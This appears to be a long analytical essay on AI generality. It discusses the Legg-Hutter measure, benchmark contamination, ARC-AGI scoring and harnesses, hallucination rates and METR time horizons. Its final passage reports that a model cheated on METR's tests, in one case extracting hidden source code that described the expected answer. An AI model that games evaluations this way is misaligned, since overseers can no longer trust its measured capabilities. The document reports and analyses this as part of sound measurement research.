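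- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen universal Turing machine. Its name is Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. One extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Success in simpler environments counts for more. For example, two environments with complexities of 3 and 5 bits have weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125 from the two. If the rewards are reversed, it scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075.

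Agents can score differently on this measure despite the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when every problem has the same weight. An agent can score highly here by finding simple regularities first, much as scientists prefer simple explanations.

However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the number of environments is infinite and there is no general method for finding *K*. Suppose some program could calculate the complexity of any text. A programmer could then write a second program that goes through all possible texts in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. The second program would be perhaps a few thousand bits longer than the first. If its total length is below a billion bits, it prints a text that, by definition, no program that short can print. If the program is longer, a larger threshold produces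 the same contradiction, so no program can calculate *K* for every text. The same argument works for environments, since a program can search through their descriptions too.

The choice of universal machine is a further problem. Chess might need only a short program on one machine but a longer program than some obscure puzzle on another. The difference in program length between two machines has a fixed limit, but it can still be large enough to change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledged practical obstacles to turning their definition into a usable test.

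### Adaptation in place of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author propose giving up the term AGI. They argue that a definition of AI's goal should be feasible, consistent and assessable. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system can be highly capable in every computable environment. They consider it inconsistent to define generality as matching humans, because they think humans are not general. They also think definitions based on performance are hard to assess, because testers would need an endless list of benchmarks. They blame confusion over the definition for claims that AGI has already arrived, citing Agüera y Arcas and Norvig as an example.

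Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Their definition is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, though they reject his use of the word "general" and his preference for human benchmarks.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue against complete generality partly on the grounds that energy is limited. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks should do better. This assumes that each task needs its own share. A child who learns long multiplication can multiply any two whole numbers, given enough paper, without learning each product separately. The argument works for tasks with nothing in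 common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept elsewhere that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure.

A large enough finite agent could come as close as one likes to the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure without being good at everything. The weights their formula gives to environments add up to no more than 1, so all the environments beyond some level of complexity together contribute almost nothing to the score. The objection that their standard is infeasible is therefore a little too strong in theory. It is fair in practice, because the agent might have to be impossibly large and nobody could calculate its score.

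Actual systems provide better evidence for specialisation. AlphaFold made its great advance in predicting the shapes of proteins with a design and training aimed at that one problem. Training on several tasks at once can also make a network worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same weights. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that predicts how proteins fold should not be the same one that folds laundry.

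They allow, however, that a single system might match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Some large models already work partly like this, using different subsets of their weights for different inputs. Such a system could be general as a whole, just as the ENIAC was a general-purpose computer even though its multiplier could only multiply. The evidence from AlphaFold is therefore a reason to build specialised parts, but it doesn't settle whether the whole system should be broad.

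### Their answer to Hassabis

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had backed him on X. They deny confusing general with universal intelligence, and say that humans have neither. They call it far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

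They are right that any useful account of generality must include resources. A system that would need a trillion years to learn a task is no use to someone who needs it done this week. Most of the missing abilities that Hassabis himself listed at Davos, such as learning from a few examples, are ways to do more with limited resources.

Their doubt about Turing-completeness is weaker. A brain alone has finite memory, as every computer does, but LeCun had already granted that a person with enough paper is Turing-complete. The "tiny sliver" argument repeats LeCun's count and has the same defect, because an SAI system, or even the best computer anyone could build, would also handle only a sliver. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their own proposal to tasks that humans can do or that are useful, and a defender of AGI can restrict "general" in the same way.

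People can also discover their blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues name several, including people's inability to echolocate or play chess as well as a computer, and the statistical mistakes that psychologists have documented. People have built sonar, chess computers and statistical software to deal with them. This supports Hassabis, who cited the invention of chess and modern technology as evidence of generality. It doesn't fully answer LeCun, who was talking about unaided brains, and a critic could reasonably say that the ability belongs to the sonar rather than its user.

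### How fast, and at which tasks?

Speed of adaptation captures something that universality leaves out, much as Lewandowski and colleagues' notion of programmability does. The ENIAC's conversion in 1948, for example, made the machine quicker to adapt to new tasks.

However, measured learning speed depends on which tasks are chosen and how they are weighted. Suppose one system needs an hour to learn bookkeeping and nine hours to learn chess, while another needs four hours for each. On a simple average, the second is faster, at four hours compared with five. If bookkeeping counts for three-quarters of the score, the first is faster, at three hours compared with four. The researchers would also have to decide how well a system must perform before it counts as having learned a task, and whether to measure the time, examples or energy it uses.

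Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say that the exact definition is largely irrelevant to their argument. That may be true of their case for abandoning AGI, but a test for SAI needs a definition because somebody has to choose the tasks. Definitions based on performance have the same problem, as does the Legg-Hutter measure, where the choice of universal machine determines how much weight each environment gets. SAI is also broader than its emphasis on specialisation suggests. To exceed humans at any task they can do, a system would need to learn medicine, plumbing, chess and composition, even if it learned each only on request. Most people would call a system with that range general.

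The proposal does change which evidence matters. A high score on a familiar exam may reflect what a system learned in training, while rapid progress on an unfamiliar task is evidence that it can adapt. LeCun has since used this distinction to argue that current language models are not intelligent. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports his view that intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without prior training. He cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would accept much of that standard, since their case also rests on tasks the models weren't trained to do, but they think the models of 2023 had already met it.

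## How language models take on tasks they were not trained for

In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five respects in which language models had become general:

- Topics: the training text covers anything that people write about online.
- Tasks: a single model can answer questions, summarise, translate, tell stories and call on other software.
- Modalities: many models accept images as well as text, and some handle sound, video or signals from a robot.
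- Languages: large models converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between two of them even if the training data contain no translations for that pair.
- Instructability: a user can set the model a new task in the prompt.

The first four could come largely from broad training. A model trained on text about law, cooking and astronomy might answer questions about all three and still fail at anything else. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig particularly emphasize the fifth, which depends on in-context learning, because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task somebody can describe.

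The claim about modalities was partly a forecast, since they wrote that models could "in principle" handle any kind of sensor or motor. There is now some evidence for it. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, and Fable also beat most AI systems built to control robots. Anthropic says the model has improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on, which does not rule out training on similar tasks.

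### A new task in a prompt

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two ways to give a model a new task. In zero-shot learning, the user describes the task without examples. In few-shot learning, the user gives a few inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a new input. One of their zero-shot examples is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters.

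The same task can become a few-shot prompt:

rich → poor, give → take, cold →

Without the two pairs, the model might well follow "cold" with "weather" or "water". Attention lets the network use the pairs when it processes the last arrow, which makes opposites much more likely. The weights stay the same, so the model will not remember the task in a new conversation.

The examples do not determine which opposite is correct, because two rules fit them:

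| Rule | rich | give | cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite | poor | take | hot |
| Give an opposite with the same number of letters | poor | take | warm |

A model might reasonably answer "hot", the more common opposite. More pairs like "hard → soft" would not help, since they fit both rules. A pair like "happy → upset" is a better clue, because the more obvious answer, "sad", has a different number of letters from "happy". A sentence stating the rule would be clearer still.

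### What happens inside the model

Researchers understand parts of this process. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism they called the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. Two attention heads (attention mechanisms that each do their own mixing) in different layers produce this effect:

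1. The first head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector for "Okafor" now also carries "Mrs".
2. At the later "Mrs", the second head looks for a vector that carries this record, finds "Okafor" and copies it.

Olsson and colleagues found that models developed induction heads at about the same point in training at which they abruptly became better at using earlier text. Switching these heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

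Copying cannot produce "warm", because the word does not appear in the prompt. In 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues reported a mechanism that could produce it. They gave models many prompts containing example pairs, such as words with their opposites, and averaged the output of a few attention heads to get a single vector. When they added this vector to a model's internal values while it processed a new word without examples, the model often produced that word's opposite. The examples had apparently selected an operation the model had already learned in training.

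Sewon Min and colleagues found further support for this in 2022. They gave models examples of classification tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, but assigned the labels at random. Accuracy usually fell only a little. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to recognise the kind of task.

Other experiments show that a network with fixed weights can do more than recognise a familiar task. Shivam Garg and colleagues, also in 2022, trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs from randomly chosen linear functions. Given examples from a linear function that was not used in training, the networks predicted its outputs about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Training had, however, prepared them for functions of that type. All these networks were far smaller than the models of 2026, and nobody can fully explain in-context learning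 in the largest ones.

### A prompt compared with a program

After its conversion in 1948, the ENIAC had fixed wiring, and people reprogrammed it by setting digits on its function tables. Similarly, a prompt changes what a language model does without changing its weights.

A program, however, specifies every step. To make the ENIAC supply opposites, someone would have had to enter a list of them, coded as numbers. The user of a language model only has to indicate that they want opposites, and the model supplies the words. Prompts are therefore short and easy to write, but they leave a lot unspecified. A conditional transfer has a fixed meaning, whereas a model's choice between "hot" and "warm" depends on its training and sometimes on a random draw. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the user still cannot work out the answer from the prompt's wording, because no manual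 defines how each word affects the network.

Small changes to a prompt can therefore matter. In 2022, Yao Lu and colleagues found that reordering the examples in a prompt could move a model from close to the best known accuracy to little better than guessing. Later training in following instructions has probably made such extreme cases rarer. The problem of programmability still arises when a prompt fails, because the wording may be at fault or the model may lack the ability, whereas a programmer can go through a failed program and find the faulty instruction.

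Only tests can establish that a language model will handle a new task, and they must include something the model has not already practised. Nobody can tell from the model's design, the way an engineer could with the ENIAC.

### Scores and training data

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high benchmark scores largely reflect training on the test items. One of their examples is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems from public Python projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. Developers reported scores near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

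In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report results on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the published solutions without looking them up, presumably because the benchmark and the projects it draws on were public.

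Faulty tests lower scores, while memorised solutions raise them. About 82 of the audited problems were faulty, which is 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every sound problem might therefore score only about 84%, and one that scored much higher may have remembered what the faulty tests required.

A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes commercial code that is not public. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it appeared, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. This gap is weaker evidence of memorisation than it appears, because the problems in SWE-bench Pro are also longer and harder. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that difficulty accounts for some of the gap.

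Landgrebe and Smith also cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. Landgrebe and Smith are right that researchers can rarely rule out such exposure. Models may also succeed on questions whose answers they have not seen, but researchers cannot determine this from ordinary benchmarks.

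### Is there a common ability?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a pattern in test scores. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and explained this by a common factor, *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for such a factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

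His method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

For five tests, the share is 20% if they are unrelated (*r* = 0) and 90% if *r* is 0.875. Krakauer found a share of 90% among 19 models that had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. In tests of people, the share is typically 40 to 60%.

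Part of this result comes from progress over time, since a model from 2025 usually beats one from 2023 at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend, the share fell to 77%. Among models released close together, the share was 92% for seven from the year to March 2024 and 77% for seven from the following six months. He attributes this fall to specialisation, as developers began to add long reasoning and tools, and concludes that AI is becoming more diverse rather than moving toward a single general ability.

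The evidence for the common factor is stronger than the evidence for its decline. The two groups compared are very small, with seven models each, and the average score rose from 59% in the first to 80% in the second. As models approach the maximum score, the real differences between them shrink, which could lower the correlations even if the models are not specialising. The lowest figure in the study, 64%, comes from only four models and four benchmarks, and Krakauer accepts that it cannot be tested for significance.

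He also argues that the models have hidden trade-offs, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative after he removed the common factor, with a mean of −0.24. This general pattern is not evidence of a trade-off. Removing a factor to which five tests contribute equally makes the remainders of each model's five scores add up to zero, so the correlations average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Individual pairs may still be informative.

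Even a strong common factor would not establish that a model is general. Pocket calculators that differed in their number of working digits would have a strong common factor too, because those with more digits would do better at both addition and multiplication. Krakauer's result describes how models differ from one another, not how far any one of them can go beyond its training.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

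The ARC-AGI tests (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) address that question more directly. Chollet introduced the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. Each puzzle is a few-shot learning task with its own unstated rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. In a very simple puzzle, a blue square in the top row might become an entirely blue top row in one pair, and a red square in the middle row might become an entirely red middle row in another.

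People solve a puzzle from the first test in about 30 seconds. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answer without first working through the problem still do poorly on this test, and clear progress began only with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 in late 2024. This counts against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the models of 2023 were already competent at new tasks. They could reply that they meant tasks posed in ordinary language rather than coloured grids, but the puzzles require little more than finding a simple rule from examples.

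ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or steps and take people about five minutes each. More than 400 people without special training took part in the trials, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every puzzle was solved by at least two people.

In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The winners of that year's ARC Prize contest reached 24% with a small model they had trained on artificial puzzles and trained further during the test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%, according to a table OpenAI published with the model.

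The foundation itself doubts that such scores still measure adaptation to new tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, had evidently been trained on ARC puzzles. ARC's data files use numbers for colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, and the model's written reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" even though the foundation's test prompt did not mention ARC or this code.

The test puzzles were private, so the model had probably not memorised their answers. But developers can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the correct ones. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle may be of a familiar type even if its details are new. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both tests, intentionally or not.

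### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced puzzles with short video games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, the player must get through something like a maze with guards and moving patrols.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games differed enough, they tested whether one program less than half as long as two separate programs could solve both. They also rejected any level after a game's first if random play could win it too often. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made these different from the public ones.

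Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed without having seen them before. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person can.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level, and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, the level score is

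(*h* / *a*)²

Scores are capped slightly above 100%. Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If a model completes the first three levels using twice as many actions as a human and then gets stuck, each of those levels scores 25% and the game scores 25% × 6/15 = 10%.

This formula makes low scores look worse than a simple count of completed levels would. A model that completed only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as a human, would score about 0.7%. At the benchmark's release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both later models. By the end of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

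ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. By the end of November, IT之家's weekly model ranking, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), included newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. These models could improve on the 62.7% score, but there is almost no room to improve on 99.9%.

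With OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could complete the games. Astra kept track of the player's position and its own plans by writing notes in a shorthand it devised, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

The comparison looks different if efficiency is measured in money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the private set's 55 games. The human testers received about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so its choice to count actions rather than money matters a great deal to whether a system qualifies.

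### Which system is being called general?

Astra's two scores come from the same weights. The network keeps nothing between calls, so a harness has to select what the model receives before each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described how the official harness did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the record of moves and the brief notes in the model's replies. Once this history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

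OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the private reasoning and replacing old text with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and it ends its account by recommending its own interface to developers. But the foundation's later tests of Astra also found a large effect. The "Provider Adapter" in this table is the harness with OpenAI's memory features:

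| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra also scores lower with low effort than with none, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which this harness keeps.

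TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for models released within the same few months.

ARC Prize argues for the standard harness because it treats every developer's model alike, and because a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. But the people who set the human baseline remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter is closer to their situation in this respect, and it contains no advice about the games.

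Other harnesses do contain such advice, or at least were designed by people who knew some of the games. A team at Duke University built one that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The team's design had evidently solved one kind of problem without making the model more adaptable.

Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the company's own harness, more than three times the model's official score. Such a claim is hard to assess without knowing whether the games were private. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

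A harness can reasonably be counted as part of a general system if it stays the same when the task changes. OpenAI uses the same two memory settings for ordinary conversations and for programming, so it is fair to count them. Anyone who cites the 99.9% score as evidence of generality should therefore attribute it to Astra together with its memory management. If a harness contains someone's solution to a particular kind of game, much of the credit for the score belongs to that person.

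OpenAI may still have trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize can keep its test games private, but the first public games appeared in July 2025, more than a year before Astra. A system that learned from some games how to work out the rules of others would still have learned something general. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games all have fixed rules and a definite end, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim covers nearly any information task that people can do and describe, including many that have neither.

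## Whether errors count against generality

The models of 2023 invented scholarly citations, repeated biases from their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit these flaws but argue that people have many of them too, and that fixing every one would mean building a superintelligence, which they call "a whole other project".

This answers critics who demand perfection, but few do. An accountant who makes an occasional mistake can still be competent at tax returns, but one who gets every third return wrong is not. So the dispute is about how many errors, and what kinds, a system can make and still count as competent.

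### Marcus's reply

A week after the essay appeared, Marcus and Ernest Davis called it an "epic act of goal-post shifting" in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). The goalposts were criteria Marcus had drawn up in 2022 after consulting Goertzel and Legg, including reliability comparable to a person's. They said that current models failed "especially" on reliability. The models could not count, multiply five-digit numbers or keep to the rules of chess, although their training text presumably explained how to do all of this.

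Marcus and Davis quote the comparison with the ENIAC but do not dispute what it says about the ENIAC. They attack the third premise of the argument, that models perform competently on new tasks. Two of their other points come closer to the analogy:

- Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and these turned out to be useful for training neural networks and mining cryptocurrency. The Web also outgrew its original purpose. Neither is AGI, so wide usefulness is not enough.
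- In 2023, people working on robotics, planning and game playing made little use of the kind of network behind language models. If these models were AGI, Marcus and Davis say, presumably everybody would use them for everything.

The first point is a good objection to inferring intelligence from generality in the Turing sense. It is a weaker objection to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because nobody can ask a graphics chip in English to summarise a letter. The second point is weak, because people use calculators for sums that an accountant could do, and laboratories kept using differential analysers for years after the ENIAC started running.

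The emphasis on reliability suggests an objection to the fourth premise, although Marcus and Davis don't put it this way. If AGI must by definition be as reliable as a human, then unreliability counts against a language model in a way that slowness never counted against the ENIAC.

### Broken parts and wrong answers

When the ENIAC failed, a part had usually stopped working as designed, often a vacuum tube. Operators could detect this by running a problem with a known answer, or by running the same problem twice and comparing the results. They could then step slowly through the program, reading each accumulator's number from small neon lamps, until they found the faulty unit. Intermittent faults, like those of April 1948, made this harder. But the program determined the correct result of every step, so the operators could always compare the machine's output with it.

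A language model can invent a court case without malfunctioning. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. This was a poor check because the same network produced both the cases and the answer. The opposing lawyers discovered the problem when they couldn't find the cases.

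On the ENIAC, the closest equivalent to a language model's confident, unflagged error is a mistake in the program. The machine executes every instruction correctly but produces a wrong table that looks as good as a correct one, and a second run produces the same table. A programmer could correct the faulty instruction permanently, whereas rewording a prompt may remove an error in one case without revealing where else it will occur.

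Much of this difference is one of degree, and it depends on how hard an answer is to check. Looking up a court case takes a minute, and a programmer can run automatic tests on a model's code. In such cases an error mainly wastes time, as a fault on the ENIAC did. But if someone asks a model whether a medical study is sound, checking the answer may take as much work and expertise as producing it. A fast but unreliable model is then of little use to someone who needs a dependable answer.

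### Which complaints of 2023 still hold

The complaint about five-digit multiplication is out of date. In 2024, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled with numbers of more than four digits, but that the reasoning model o1 could multiply nine-digit numbers with fair accuracy. In early 2025, o3-mini handled up to about thirteen digits. A chatbot that can run code doesn't need this skill. Smaller models still make mistakes in long calculations, as Qiao and colleagues found with their 30-operator expressions.

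Language models improved less evenly at chess. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for them that Google's Kaggle platform held in August 2025, but Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games because it repeatedly failed to find a legal move.

Invented facts remain a problem. Researchers call a confident false statement a hallucination, but they calculate hallucination rates in several ways. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of this table follow from the first three:

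| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right | 33% | 99% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini's hallucination rate is therefore 26%, 54% or 33%, depending on the definition. The company Artificial Analysis uses the last definition. In November 2025, it gave Gemini 3 Pro a rate of 88% on its own set of difficult questions, although that model also had the highest share of correct answers, 53%. The model gave wrong answers to about 41% of all the questions.

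These tests use hard questions that models must answer from memory. Hallucinations are less common in ordinary use. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, on typical ChatGPT requests with web search on, 4.8% of answers from GPT-5 with reasoning contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for o3. OpenAI was evaluating its own models, and all the rates given here predate the leading models of late 2026.

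Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models encourages hallucination. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of guessing correctly gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses half a point on average, so the model should decline to answer. The comparison in the table supports their argument, since the two models gave about the same number of correct answers but o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors. A model that responds "I don't know" has still failed to answer the question, but the user knows to look elsewhere.

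### Small errors in long tasks

An error rate that hardly matters for one question can ruin a long task. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is *p*ⁿ:

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
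| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With 99.9% success per step, a system completes a thousand steps without error only about 37% of the time.

The ENIAC was unreliable over a day of use but extremely reliable per operation. The original machine could perform 5,000 additions a second, or 18 million in an hour. To have even a 50% chance of getting through an hour of continuous addition, it had to fail less than once in about 26 million additions. In 1954, it ran for 116 hours without a fault. Language models, by contrast, can fail on a single short question.

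Agüera y Arcas and Norvig discuss a related effect in research by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit product right 90% of the time, it gets the whole product right only 35% of the time. Raising per-digit accuracy to 99% raises accuracy on the whole product to 90%. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use such cases to argue that intelligence grows gradually and only seems to jump when a test gives no partial credit. This is a good point about how to measure progress, but someone who needs the product can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits correct.

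Checking for errors can make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose each step still fails one time in a thousand, but a check catches and corrects 90% of the failures. The remaining failure rate is one in ten thousand, so the chance of completing a thousand steps rises from 37% to 90%. An agent that writes software does something like this when it runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. The formula also treats every error as fatal, while in a real task many errors are harmless or easy to repair later.

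However, a check may miss the errors that matter. If a model misinterprets a request and then writes its own tests, the tests may contain the same error.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how a model's success depends on the length of a task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then has a model attempt the task several times. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and models usually finish much faster than people.

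METR's curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

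If Opus 4.5 had the same chance of failure for each minute of human work, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was much lower, which means that it failed some fairly short tasks while completing some very long ones, so length alone did not determine difficulty. On the curve fitted to its actual results, its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

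Errors on repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, and a perfect checker picks out any correct solution, one attempt per task solves half of all the tasks and five attempts solve about 66%. If every task had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, five attempts would solve 97%. Repetition helps with occasional slips, as it did on the ENIAC, but not with tasks that the model consistently gets wrong.

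### How far to trust the measurements

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and revised its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon from 289 to 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

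Later models soon completed most of the suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is therefore one of the last within the suite's range. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is roughly nine times the figure for Opus 4.5 on the older suite.

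In November 2026, METR published an update on a new set of tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are again estimates.

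An independent reanalysis of METR's earlier data, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), gives stronger support to the trend than to the individual horizon figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Because skilled people also fail some of these tasks, the human standard is below 100%.

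Models can also cheat on tests, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A burnt-out tube could spoil a calculation, but it could not cheat on the operator's test. Checks on a capable model also have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

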